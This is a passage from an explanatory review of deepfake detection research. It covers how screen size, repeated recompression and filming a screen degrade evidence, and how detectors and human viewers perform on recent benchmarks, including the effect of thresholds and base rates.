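Phones did seem to speed up some answers. In one experiment, students used both devices and gave the tempting wrong answers about four seconds faster on the phone, but no more often. Correct answers were no faster. The speed difference was significant in the main analysis but not in a simpler one (p = 0.09), and it didn't appear in the other two experiments.

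These results count against the idea that holding a phone makes people careless. They provide little evidence about picture size, because the questionnaire was equally narrow on both devices and consisted of short, readable text. Figl and Remus also excluded some participants who weren't in a quiet place, such as those on a bus or train. This made sense for their question, but it removed one of the main differences between phone and computer use.

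Experiments in less controlled settings give mixed results. New Atlas describes two by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, who deliberately kept the noise and distractions of daily life. In the first, 116 people randomly assigned to a phone or a computer looked at emails and "tricky pictures", including a sign that seems to offer free beer but actually offers free Wi-Fi and cold beer. Phone users went through the material faster, but the researchers found few other differences.

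In the second experiment, 241 students saw fake news and phishing emails. Phone users spent less time on the fake news and reported paying less attention to it, but they found it no more credible than computer users did. Computer users clicked on more malicious links in the phishing emails than phone users did. The researchers suggest that people at a computer are in work mode and more inclined to explore.

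*Native Advertising in a Mobile Era* reports evidence to the contrary from two experiments on whether US adults could tell news from advertising made to look like news. Motivated people were better at it, but their motivation didn't make up for the extra mental effort that a mobile device required. Recognising a disguised advertisement and spotting a deepfake both require people to question something that looks ordinary. However, the clues to a disguised advertisement are mostly in the wording and labelling, which a small screen can crowd out or push out of sight.

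### How much of the gap is the screen?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to phones or computers and tested how well they identify synthetic media. Without one, the surveys can't establish how much the screen contributed to the 3.65-point gap among Kim and Kim's participants or the 5-point gap at Bowdoin. With the 512-pixel portraits, lost resolution probably contributed very little for people with normal sight. Age, familiarity with AI images and where people took the test could account for the rest. These factors could also hide a real effect of the screen if the people who chose phones in some study happened to be better at spotting fakes.

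The screen may matter more for high-definition video, and it could also matter more as generators improve. The portraits came from models available in July 2025, and viewers could still recognise most of them as fake. If newer generators leave only faint, fine flaws, a phone held upright will hide a larger share of them.

To isolate the effect of picture size, a study would need to show the same people the same kinds of clips on one screen, at a fixed distance, with some clips 13° wide and others 28°. At 60 cm, the smaller picture would be 14 cm wide, so the screen would need about 91 pixels per centimetre to show all 1,280 pixels, which is denser than most desktop monitors. If small pictures hide evidence, people should miss more fakes with fine flaws at 13° than at 28°, but about as many with coarse flaws.

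A second experiment would randomly assign people to a phone or a computer and send both groups identical files. Any drop in scores on phones beyond the effect of picture size would then come from handling the device or from where and how people use it. Judging by the spread of scores at Bowdoin, researchers would need about 240 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference with ten images each. Both surveys recruited more people than the two groups would need combined, so random assignment would have been feasible.

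## What recompression does to the evidence

Recompression removes detail from the file itself, so a larger screen can't bring it back. Most video people see online has been recompressed at least once, because platforms re-encode uploads to save storage and bandwidth. In the MIT experiment, heavy compression reduced viewers' sensitivity by nearly half. Software's sensitivity can fall even further, since many detectors rely on patterns too faint for anyone to see.

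### How compression discards detail

One minute of uncompressed high-definition video takes up about 11 gigabytes. Software called a codec shrinks it to a small fraction of that size. Most codecs, including the widely used H.264, work roughly the same way.

The platform often shrinks the picture before recompressing it. Going from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 1,280 by 720 leaves 44% of the pixels. The codec then usually keeps a brightness value for every pixel but only one set of colour values for each square of four pixels, because eyes are less sensitive to fine changes of colour. This may remove a faint colour seam along the edge of a swapped face.

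The next step is prediction. Consecutive frames are usually similar, so the codec stores a complete frame only occasionally. For most other frames, it divides the picture into blocks, finds a similar block for each in a frame it has already encoded, and records where that block is and how the new one differs. If a wall stays still, there is almost no difference to record.

The codec then converts the differences within each block into frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the block, and high frequencies describe rapid changes from one pixel to the next. This conversion loses almost no information, but the next step, quantisation, does. The codec divides each frequency value by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. During playback it multiplies by the step size again, but any value smaller than half a step was rounded to zero and stays zero.

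A single row of four pixels is enough to show the effect. (Real codecs use square blocks and start from the differences left by prediction, but the arithmetic is similar.) Suppose the brightness in a real video rises evenly across the row: 90, 100, 110, 120. A generated video has the same slope with a faint alternating pattern on top, which adds 2 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 2 from the second and fourth: 92, 98, 112, 118. The high-frequency value of each row is

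0.271 × (first pixel − fourth pixel) − 0.653 × (second pixel − third pixel)

which comes to −1.6 for the real row and 2.1 for the generated one. The table shows what a step size of 10 does to all four frequency values.

| Frequency | Real row | Generated row | Both rows after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (overall level) | 210 | 210 | 21 × 10 = 210 |
| Low | −22.3 | −20.8 | −2 × 10 = −20 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
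| High | −1.6 | 2.1 | 0 |

Both rows play back as 92, 100, 110, 118, so no detector could tell which came from the generated video. With a step size of 2, the high-frequency values would have rounded to −2 and 2, and the rows would have stayed different.

A quality setting called the constant rate factor (CRF) controls the size of the steps. In H.264, raising the CRF by six points roughly doubles the step size. Going from 23, a common setting, to the 40 used in the MIT experiment therefore makes the steps about seven times as large.

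Quantisation also removes evidence found in changes between frames. If a generated wall flickers faintly, those changes are small and round to zero. The codec then repeats the earlier block, and the wall looks steady.

### One encoding and many

Video generators typically build a small internal version of a clip and enlarge it. *Seeing What Matters* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) explains that the enlargement leaves regular patterns, which show up as sharp peaks in a chart of the video's frequencies. In their tests, compressing generated videos removed most of the peaks in the picture and all of the peaks in how the picture changed over time. The codec also added horizontal and vertical peaks, because it works in blocks, and these appeared in both real and generated videos.

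A diagonal peak from the generator survived compression, and Corvi and colleagues built their detector, WaveRep, around it. During training, they replaced other parts of each fake's frequency content with the matching parts of a real video, so the detector had to learn from the diagonal detail. WaveRep was trained on fakes from only one generator, but it averaged 94.3% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on real and on fake videos) across 15 generators. The next best detector averaged 84.0%. The researchers had compressed their own test videos with H.264, so these results show that the diagonal detail can survive ordinary compression.

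Encoding a file a second time with exactly the same settings would do little further harm. In the example above, every value is already a multiple of 10, so dividing by 10 and rounding again changes nothing. But platforms use different settings, and each codec encodes the errors left by the previous one as part of the picture and adds its own. A platform with a step size of 6 would turn the −20 into −18. Resizing the picture would also move the block edges, so the rounding would apply to different groups of pixels.

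Fine patterns can reappear during recompression, but they come from the codecs and look the same in real and fake files. Each further encoding should also do less damage, because less fine detail is left to lose.

Codec patterns cause a different problem if a collection's real and fake videos have different encoding histories. Corvi and colleagues describe MM-Det, a detector originally trained on real videos in an older format, MPEG-4 Part 2, and fakes mostly in H.264. On their tests it scored 42.4%, worse than guessing, but it scored 71.6% after they retrained it on videos that all used H.264. They attribute the low score to the mismatch, but the retraining also changed the fakes, which could explain part of the improvement.

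*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), which presents a benchmark called AIGVDBench, reports a direct test of the same mismatch, which noticeably affected only one of several common types of network. The benchmark still uses H.264 encoding for all its videos, a sensible precaution that takes little effort and rules out the problem.

### The Reality Perception Gap benchmark

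Liu and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how repeated reposting affects detection. It contains 10,000 clips, about 70% of them fake. More than half of the source footage came from YouTube videos of subjects such as crime, disasters, surveillance and war, where a convincing fake could do serious harm. Three recent generators, Wan-2.2, Hunyuan-1.5 and LTX-2, made fakes by animating the first frame of a real video. Other programs altered real clips by replacing the person, changing the lighting or extending the footage.

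The researchers measured how six platforms (Instagram, TikTok, WhatsApp, RedNote, WeChat and X) had encoded actual uploads, then imitated those settings with their own software. The CRF ranged from 10 to 24, which is much lighter compression than the CRF of 40 in the MIT experiment. They put 40% of the clips through one simulated encoding, 30% through five, 20% through ten and 10% through twenty, mixing the platforms within each chain. To stop detectors from relying on incidental differences, they also matched the lengths and frame rates of real and fake clips and removed identifying data from the files.

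None of the 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table shows six of them, including the three with the highest AUCs.

| Detector | AUC | Fakes caught at default threshold | Real clips flagged at default threshold | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.693 | 73.9% | 43.9% | 1.3% |
| Ivy-xDetector | 0.649 | 13.8% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| WaveRep | 0.638 | 11.9% | 0.5% | 14.1% |
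| Skyra-RL | 0.600 | 27.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| GenD | 0.570 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| FIRE | 0.545 | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |

D3 ranked the clips best overall, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught barely more fakes than random scoring would. WaveRep did best at that rate, but if one video in 1,000 were fake, only about one in 72 of WaveRep's alarms would be correct.

These scores don't show whether reposting was the cause, because the fakes also came from newer generators than those behind most of the detectors' training material. Liu and colleagues therefore ran four detectors on AIGVDBench, on their own videos before the simulated platform encoding, and on the same videos after 5 to 30 encodings. The table gives the AUCs for three of the detectors. The last figures for WaveRep and Skyra-RL are calculated from the AUC losses the researchers report.

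| Detector | AIGVDBench | New videos before platform encoding | Same videos after repeated encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.98 | 0.93 | about 0.52 |
| Skyra-RL | 0.74 | 0.63 | about 0.57 |
| D3 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 |

WaveRep's score fell by only 0.05 on the new videos, then by another 0.41 after those videos had been through the chain. The second drop comes from the encoding alone, and the score was already near 0.5 after five encodings. WaveRep relies on diagonal detail that can survive one encoding but fades as encodings accumulate. Its score on the full benchmark was higher, at 0.638, probably because 40% of those clips had been encoded only once.

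Skyra-RL showed the opposite pattern, losing 0.11 of AUC on the new videos and 0.06 from the encoding. It uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and it explains its verdicts in words. Liu and colleagues write that it is far more robust to recompression than WaveRep. But before the encoding, its AUC on the new videos was 0.63, only 0.13 above guessing, and the encoding removed nearly half of that margin.

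Detectors do worse on new videos both because generators improved and because the subjects of the videos changed. A detector trained on clean stock footage might struggle with grainy war footage regardless of which program faked it.

Recompression hardly affected D3 because it relies on movement. According to the paper that introduced it, *D3* (2025), it measures second-order change, or how the change between frames itself changes, much as acceleration describes a change in speed. Real objects have inertia, and video generators don't imitate the resulting patterns well. D3 measures these patterns in a general-purpose image model's summary of each frame, so losing faint pixel detail should matter little. In the paper's own tests with still-image compression (JPEG), its best version fell only from 98.5 to 94.5 at the heaviest setting. On the videos from Liu and colleagues, however, it was weak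 even before compression.

In the benchmark, 60% of clips had at least five encodings, which may be more than most clips go through in practice. Sharing a clip within a platform usually doesn't create a new encoding, because other people watch the same stored file. A new encoding normally happens when someone saves a clip and uploads it again. Popular clips may go through this many times, but the benchmark doesn't establish how many do. Its comparison on identical videos also jumps from no encodings to five, so it doesn't show how much WaveRep's performance drops after the first.

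Other detectors have done reasonably well on files re-encoded only once. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports an average AUC above 0.92 at a CRF of 28 on one collection, and almost no change on another. *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (2026) reports accuracy of 74.16% at a CRF of 30, a drop of no more than 16%. Both teams were testing their own methods. Their results are compatible with WaveRep's collapse after five encodings, which can remove evidence that survives a single one.

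### Phone cameras and human viewers

Because D3 relies on movement, it is more likely to flag real footage that has camera flaws. Liu and colleagues included real clips with flaws such as shifting focus, grain and colour fringes at sharp edges, and D3's false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on these than on ordinary real footage. The rates for two other detectors, SPLIT and VideoFACT, were each about 20 points higher. Phones routinely produce these flaws, so such detectors could be especially likely to flag genuine eyewitness footage.

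Two detectors that use vision-language models did worse on the fakes showing crime, war, accidents, disasters or surveillance footage. Ivy-xDetector caught about a third as many of these as of other fakes, and Skyra-RL's hit rate was 12.6 points lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that poor picture quality and chaotic movement make these scenes look authentic, since real footage of such events often looks the same.

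Liu and colleagues also asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips from the benchmark, 12 of them fake. The undergraduates were right 55.0% of the time and the specialists 52.1%. They point out that someone who called every clip fake would have scored 54.5%. The two groups together instead caught 44.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 33.1% of the real clips. These rates give a d′ of about 0.30, which means participants had a slight ability to tell real clips from fake ones, and a c of about 0.29, which means they were reluctant to answer "fake".

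The survey can't show how much recompression contributed, because nobody judged uncompressed versions of the clips. The undergraduates did best, at 65%, on the four clips in the compression category and worst, at 40%, on the category with three extended videos and one real clip. With so few clips in each category, these differences may reflect the particular videos more than the kind of fakery.

### Filming a screen

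Some videos are copied more roughly, by someone filming a screen with a phone. *Through the Lens* (Tariq, Heo and colleagues, 2025) mentions a deepfake, shown on television, of Vladimir Putin declaring martial law. A phone recording of the broadcast then circulated on X.

Such recordings often show moiré, the wavy bands that appear when two fine grids overlap. Here the grids are the pixels of the screen and those of the camera's sensor. If their spacings are a and b, the bands repeat at a distance of

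a × b / |a − b|

If screen pixels land 1.05 sensor pixels apart, the combined pattern repeats every 1 × 1.05 / 0.05, or 21, sensor pixels. Two grids too fine to notice can therefore produce a broad pattern, which compression is less likely to remove than fine grain.

Tariq and colleagues played 401 real and 401 fake videos from five collections on four screens. They filmed each screen with two phones, with the room lights on and off, which produced 12,832 recordings. They then ran 15 detectors on the originals and the recordings. The average AUC fell by 9.5 percentage points on recordings from an iPhone 13 and by 12.0 on those from a Samsung S22 Plus. The largest loss was 25.4 points. The AUC of the best detector, CCViT, fell from 0.95 to about 0.845. Lighting made a difference of only one to three points for the three detectors whose results they compared on it.

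Software that removes moiré made detectors perform even worse on the filmed videos. They had lost 10.1 points on average before the cleaning, and they lost 14.7 after it. Tariq and colleagues conclude that the cleaning also removed some of the artifacts that detectors need.

Filming a screen also changes sharpness, colour and resolution, so moiré may not account for the whole loss. In a smaller test, one type of artificial moiré lowered the score of a detector called MAT by 21.4 points but raised that of another, CADDM, by 13.8. All the fakes came from older collections, including FaceForensics++, DFDC and Celeb-DF, so the study shows that filming a screen can seriously affect detectors, but not how much it would affect current detectors on current fakes.

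### Training detectors on worn files

If detectors fail on recompressed files because they were trained on clean ones, developers can train them on files that have been through similar processing. Uploading hundreds of thousands of videos to every platform is impractical because platforms limit automated uploads. In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) instead estimate a platform's settings from a small sample of uploaded videos.

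Researchers upload a few dozen videos at each resolution to a platform and download the platform's versions. They resize each original as the platform did and find the lowest constant rate factor (CRF) that produces a file with a data rate no higher than that of the platform's copy. They average these values and use the averages to compress as many other videos as they like. The estimates became stable with about 30 videos per resolution.

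Montibeller and colleagues tested four detection networks on five kinds of face manipulation from FaceForensics++. Networks trained only on unshared videos missed many fakes that had been through Facebook or YouTube. Further training on videos processed to imitate uploads raised the share of fakes they caught about as much as training on real uploads did. One exception was NeuralTextures manipulations on YouTube, where real uploads helped more. Later tests with files shared in 2025 on Facebook, YouTube and Bluesky gave broadly similar results, though these were less consistent for Facebook and YouTube, where upload limits led to smaller samples.

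The researchers show the gains in charts and describe them as "substantial and comparable" without stating their size. They also tested each detector on the same kind of manipulation it was trained on, so the results don't show whether the gains extend to other kinds.

*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (Aliyev and Rustamov, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that measured how much a detector gains from training on several levels of compression. They trained one version of a small network on lightly compressed FaceForensics++ videos and another on several levels of H.264 compression. On test videos at a CRF of 40, training on several levels raised the AUC by 9.75 points, from about 0.86 to 0.957. When they left the heaviest level out of the training, the detector kept an estimated 88% of that gain.

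The type of compression used in training mattered. Developers often imitate video compression by saving individual frames as JPEGs, which is easier but leaves out the prediction between frames. At a CRF of 40, detectors trained on real H.264 files scored 7.48 points higher than detectors trained on JPEG versions with the same average amount of distortion.

The results were less encouraging outside FaceForensics++. On 1,000 videos from DFDC, the version trained on several compression levels scored 11.68 points lower than the one trained on light compression alone. On WildDeepfake, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Aliyev and Rustamov treat these checks as exploratory, but the results suggest that training on several compression levels could make a detector more robust on familiar footage while making it worse on unfamiliar footage.

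Special network designs for compressed video may matter less than the files used for training. In *Robust deepfake detection in compressed videos with scalable network strategies*, Perelli, Micheletto and colleagues train a network on randomly chosen compression levels and have it estimate the level as well as judge whether the face is fake. They report better detection of compressed fakes on FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. Aliyev and Rustamov also tested a more elaborate design that estimated the compression level, but they detected no difference between it and a plain network with the same training data and settings.

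Training also appeared to help with filmed screens. Further training raised the detector MAT's accuracy on Tariq and colleagues' lightly compressed recordings from 66.1% to 91.8%. But before any such training, two other detectors scored about 99% on heavily compressed recordings and 96% on lightly compressed ones. Heavier compression should have lowered their accuracy by removing evidence, so the real and fake recordings may have differed in some incidental way that made the test easier.

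### The NTIRE contests

Two contests at NTIRE 2026, a computer vision workshop, tested how well new detectors cope with degraded still images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest for wholly generated images, which used 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators. The organisers put half of the test images through one to five random changes in a row, such as blurring, added noise or compression.

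| Team | AUC on unaltered images | AUC on degraded images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.025 |
| Ant International | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.025 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.979 | 0.925 | 0.054 |
| vincentlc | 0.953 | 0.873 | 0.080 |
| Shallow Real | 0.995 | 0.834 | 0.162 |

Shallow Real was almost as good as the winners on unaltered images but finished ninth on degraded ones, so a test on unaltered images alone would have been a poor guide to its robustness. The contest results show how much performance each detector still lost on degraded images, but not how much robustness training had helped, because the organisers didn't compare each detector with a version that lacked such training.

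Training on damaged images is evidently not enough by itself. The entrant vincentlc degraded every training image and still lost 0.08. The two leading teams also used several very large models and a million or more training images. Ant International's system is slow as a result. It checks about 2.2 images per second on a high-end processor, so a million images would take more than five days.

A small drop in AUC can also mean a large drop in the share of fakes caught at a strict threshold. Under the bell-curve assumptions, MICV's AUCs correspond to catching about 95% of unaltered fakes and 65% of degraded ones at a 1% false-alarm rate. For Shallow Real, the figures would be 91% and 17%. Real detectors can depart widely from these assumptions, as D3 did in the benchmark from Liu and colleagues.

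The other contest covered face swaps and faces with altered expressions. Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, gave entrants a small sample of degraded faces and then ranked the leading teams on a private set. The best AUC on the private set was 0.917. Without scores on undegraded versions of the same faces, we can't tell how much the degradation lowered the score. Ant International led on the public test with 0.923 but fell to 0.869 on the private set, which added another forgery method and two more kinds of degradation.

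Neither contest used video, and none of the training experiments tested a chain of platforms. WaveRep's training included compressed videos, yet it fell to near chance within five encodings. Training on whole chains might work better, because it would teach a detector to rely on evidence that survives recompression, and D3's steady AUC of about 0.69 shows that some evidence does. But no training can recover values that have been rounded to zero, so if a fake differs from real footage only in those values, even an ideal detector would have to guess.

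## Detectors and people on everyday footage

A good benchmark score has so far been a poor guide to how well a detector does on everyday footage. People also do worse on some newer fakes, but detectors' performance dropped more than people's in both of the studies below that tested the two groups on an easier and a harder collection.

### Files from circulation

In 2024, users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service that opened first to journalists and fact-checkers, uploaded files they suspected were fake. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines these uploads with posts that X users had flagged. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

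The paper tested nine openly available detectors on the circulating files, three each for video, audio and images. Their AUCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.63, compared with 0.87 to 1.00 on the test data from the detectors' original papers. The paper reports average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video figures in its table give 41%. These percentages understate the loss, because a detector whose AUC falls by 50%, from 1.0 to 0.5, is no better than guessing.

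Commercial detectors did better. The best of the 22 that Chandra and colleagues tested reached AUCs of 0.79 for video, 0.93 for audio and 0.90 for images. The audio figure is probably inflated, because the labels partly depended on commercial detectors. When the labelling team couldn't trace a recording to a source, it labelled the recording fake only if it had audible flaws and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

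Newer training material may explain much of the commercial detectors' advantage. After further training on 60% of the collection, the best research detector for video scored 0.82 on the remaining 40%, about the same as the best commercial one. Even after this training, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which any forger can add.

Chandra and colleagues write that no detector matched human forensic analysts, whom they credit with at least 90% accuracy. They didn't test any analysts, but inferred the figure from a check in which a second labeller disagreed with the original label on fewer than 10% of files. The figure may be too high, because two labellers can agree on a wrong label. The labellers could also search for a clip's original source, which the detectors couldn't do.

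*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database. The database covers political fakes that spread on social media, mostly in the United States, and genuine items that people wrongly called fake. The table gives the best AUCs from both studies for detectors without further training.

| Files | Best research detector | Best commercial detector |
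|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, video | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, audio | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, images | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Political database, images | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Political database, videos | 0.74 | 0.78 |

OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, beat all the dedicated detectors, scoring 0.97 on the political images and 0.85 on the videos. Lin and colleagues suggest that such models may benefit from searching the web, which would help with fakes that fact-checkers have already exposed but not with new ones.

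Accuracy figures for this database are misleading because 86% of the images and 82% of the videos are fake. Someone who called every video fake would be right 82% of the time, and none of the three commercial video detectors did that well. AI or Not got 75% of the videos right, and Hive Moderation got 45%. But the reported rates imply that AI or Not caught 117 of the 141 fakes and wrongly flagged 19 of the 32 real videos, while Hive caught 48 fakes and wrongly flagged 3 real videos. Hive also had the higher AUC, at 0.78 against 0.59, so it would have done better with a lower threshold. Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary users can't find such a threshold because they have no labelled files to test it on.

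Both collections consist of files that somebody already suspected or disputed. These files are probably harder to classify than a random sample of uploads, so a detector might do better on ordinary uploads. With only 32 real political videos, one false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by about 3 percentage points.

### Do the best detectors stay the best?

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors keep their ranking on videos from new generators. They used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, and compared them with 271 real clips. The clips are clean, with no captions and a resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels, so the test covers new fakes but not degraded files.

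The researchers ran nine detectors on these clips and on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces. All nine had been trained on FaceForensics++, which dates from 2019. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on Celeb-DF++ and from 0.44 to 0.70 on DF26.

The detectors' ranking also changed. DFD-FCG came first of nine on the older fakes in Celeb-DF++, with 0.943, but eighth on the newer ones in DF26, with 0.498, slightly worse than guessing. A buyer who relied on the older results would have chosen one of the worst detectors for the newer fakes. The rank correlation between the two datasets is only 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, though nine detectors are too few for a precise estimate.

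Detectors fail partly because their training material is old. Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector, GenD-PE, on clips from a single new generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on different kinds of scene. Its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and it scored at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. When they used clips from LTX 2.3 instead, the average fell to 0.72. Developers therefore can't assume that every set of recent fakes will improve a detector.

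### Thresholds set in advance

*Reality Check* (Schäfer and Steinebach, 2026) measured how much worse audio detectors perform when their thresholds are set in advance. It tested five detectors trained on ASVspoof5, a large collection of synthetic speech, on two collections from social media. With the threshold set in advance, the F1 score of one detector, AASIST with Wav2Vec2, fell from 91.35% to 64.65% on the In-the-Wild collection.

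F1 combines precision and recall. If the label in question is "real", precision is the share of clips called real that are real, and recall is the share of real clips that the detector calls real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This detector gives higher scores to clips that seem more genuine. To get the F1 of 91.35%, the researchers used the In-the-Wild labels to find the score at which the detector misclassified equal shares of real and fake clips. At that score, 3.11, it misclassified 10.63% of each. In-the-Wild has about 20,000 real clips and 11,800 fakes, so the detector correctly accepted about 17,840 real clips and wrongly accepted about 1,260 fakes. Precision was therefore 93.4% and recall 89.4%, which together give that F1.

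An operator wouldn't have those labels, so the researchers instead used the equal-error threshold from ASVspoof5, which was 2.51. On In-the-Wild, many fakes also scored between 2 and 3, so lowering the threshold let more of them through. The reported accuracy of 81.62% and F1 of 77.56% together imply that the detector caught only about 53% of the fakes, down from 89%.

The 64.65% comes from calling a clip real if the detector gives it at least a 50% probability of being real. A 50% probability corresponds to a score of 0, far below the scores of most fakes in this collection. If the detector flagged almost no real clips as fake at this threshold, it caught about 30% of the fakes.

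The comparison needs correcting, however, because the 91.35% is the F1 for real clips alone, while the lower figures average the F1 for real clips with the F1 for fakes. The paper's results on its other collection, SocialDF, show this. Detectors that called every SocialDF clip real received 25.49%, the average of 51% for real clips and zero for fakes. Calculated the same way, the tuned threshold scores about 88.8% on In-the-Wild, so the fall to 64.65% is 24 points, not 27. The paper also reports an accuracy of 74.12% at the tuned threshold, which must be a mistake, because a detector that misclassifies 10.63% of real clips and 10.63% of fakes is right 89.37% of the time.

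Setting a threshold in advance doesn't always lower the score this much. The researchers also tried the threshold that gave the best F1 on ASVspoof5, and the detector then scored 88.05% on In-the-Wild, almost as high as with the tuned threshold. But no single rule suited every detector. For the plain version of AASIST, the 50% rule was the best of the three rules for setting a threshold in advance. It scored 67%, while the other two scored less than 50%. An operator would need to test the rules on labelled files similar to the ones the detector will receive.

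On SocialDF, which consists mainly of Instagram videos, the best detector misclassified 38% of the real clips and 38% of the fakes. Its threshold had already been tuned on that collection, so a better one couldn't have helped much.

### How rarity affects alarms

A well-chosen threshold can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 14% of fakes and flags 1% of real videos, which is about what the best detector managed on the Reality Perception Gap benchmark. A platform runs it on 100,000 videos, of which one in 1,000 is fake. The detector catches 14 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 real videos, so only 14 of its 1,013 alarms are correct.

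In general, if p is the share of fakes, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

p × H / [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

The next table applies this to the same detector at different levels of prevalence.

| Share of fakes | True alarms per 100,000 videos | False alarms per 100,000 videos | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,000 | 500 | 93% |
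| 10% | 1,400 | 900 | 61% |
| 1% | 140 | 990 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 14 | 999 | 1.4% |

The top row resembles a typical benchmark, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that 93% of the detector's alarms are correct. On a feed with one fake in 1,000, almost all of the same detector's alarms would be wrong.

Even a detector that caught all 100 fakes would raise 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the original detector's alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.014% while it still caught as many fakes. A tester would need about 21,000 real videos to be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate was below 0.014%, even if it raised no false alarms on any of them.

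A flagged video is about 14 times as likely to be fake as a video picked at random, so flags are useful for choosing which videos to give a quick check. They are not reliable enough to justify automatic deletion.

### People and software on the same items

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether people or software detect deepfakes better. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues reached both in one paper. The better of two detectors beat students on still images of faces, but students beat two other detectors on videos.

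*Unmasking Illusions* (2024) compared 110 people with five detectors on 40 videos, half of them fake, and every detector outperformed the people. *Fooling the Mind Twice* reports the scores as 87.5% to 97.5% for the detectors and 63.3% for people.

People did better than software in the comparison that tested the most detectors. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested 200 people and 95 detectors. Half the participants judged clips from DF40, a benchmark built from YouTube footage in which most people face the camera. The other half judged clips from CharadesDF, a new collection for which volunteers filmed themselves at home on their own devices doing everyday things, such as drinking coffee or opening a closet. The researchers made the CharadesDF fakes with five face-swapping models.

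| Items | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Still faces from StyleGAN2 (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 49% | 97% |
| DFDC videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 63% | 49% |
| 40 videos with sound (*Unmasking Illusions*) | 63.3% | 87.5–97.5% |
| DF40 videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | 74.3% | 61.0% |
| CharadesDF home videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | 78.4% | 53.7% |

The software figures for DF40 and CharadesDF are averages over all the detectors, but anyone choosing a detector would try to pick a better one than average. The choice matters on DF40, where the detectors' scores varied widely. On CharadesDF, picking a good detector would have helped little, because nearly all of them scored close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

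A detector's score depends heavily on how closely the test resembles its training material, which explains much of the disagreement. The detector that scored 97% on still faces detects traces left by GANs, and a GAN had made those faces. The one that scored 49% on videos had not been trained on DFDC.

How well people detect deepfakes depends on the fakes. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) notes that in eight earlier video studies, people recognised between 23% and 87% of the fakes, but always between 75% and 88% of the real clips. Still faces seem especially hard. According to *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), many studies found that untrained people performed close to chance on high-quality fake faces.

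*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports an unusually high average d′ of 7.01 for people who caught about 71% of fakes. This score deserves caution because a single viewer with those figures would wrongly flag only about one real video in 20 billion.

### Why newer generators change the result

People scored 78.4% on home videos, much higher than in studies of newer generators, most likely because the home videos contained face swaps made with publicly available tools. Face-swapping software has to fit a new face onto a head that turns, moves away from the camera or disappears behind a cup, and can leave flaws that anyone can see. A modern video generator creates the whole scene, so there is no join between a real head and a fake face.

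Shykula and colleagues asked the same volunteers to judge silent five-second clips from DF26 and from two collections of older kinds of fake. There were an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Collection | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 | 0.02 |
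| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 | 0.04 |
| DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Participants flagged 52.6% of the AI-generated videos as fake, more than twice the 24% rate at which they flagged real ones. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as people's accuracy on AI-generated videos, and the text calls it barely above chance, but someone who couldn't tell the clips apart would flag both kinds equally often. Participants' overall accuracy was about 64%, and under the usual bell-curve assumptions their d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the best detector. The paper's title, which says we can't tell fake from real anymore, is too strong for the results as a whole.

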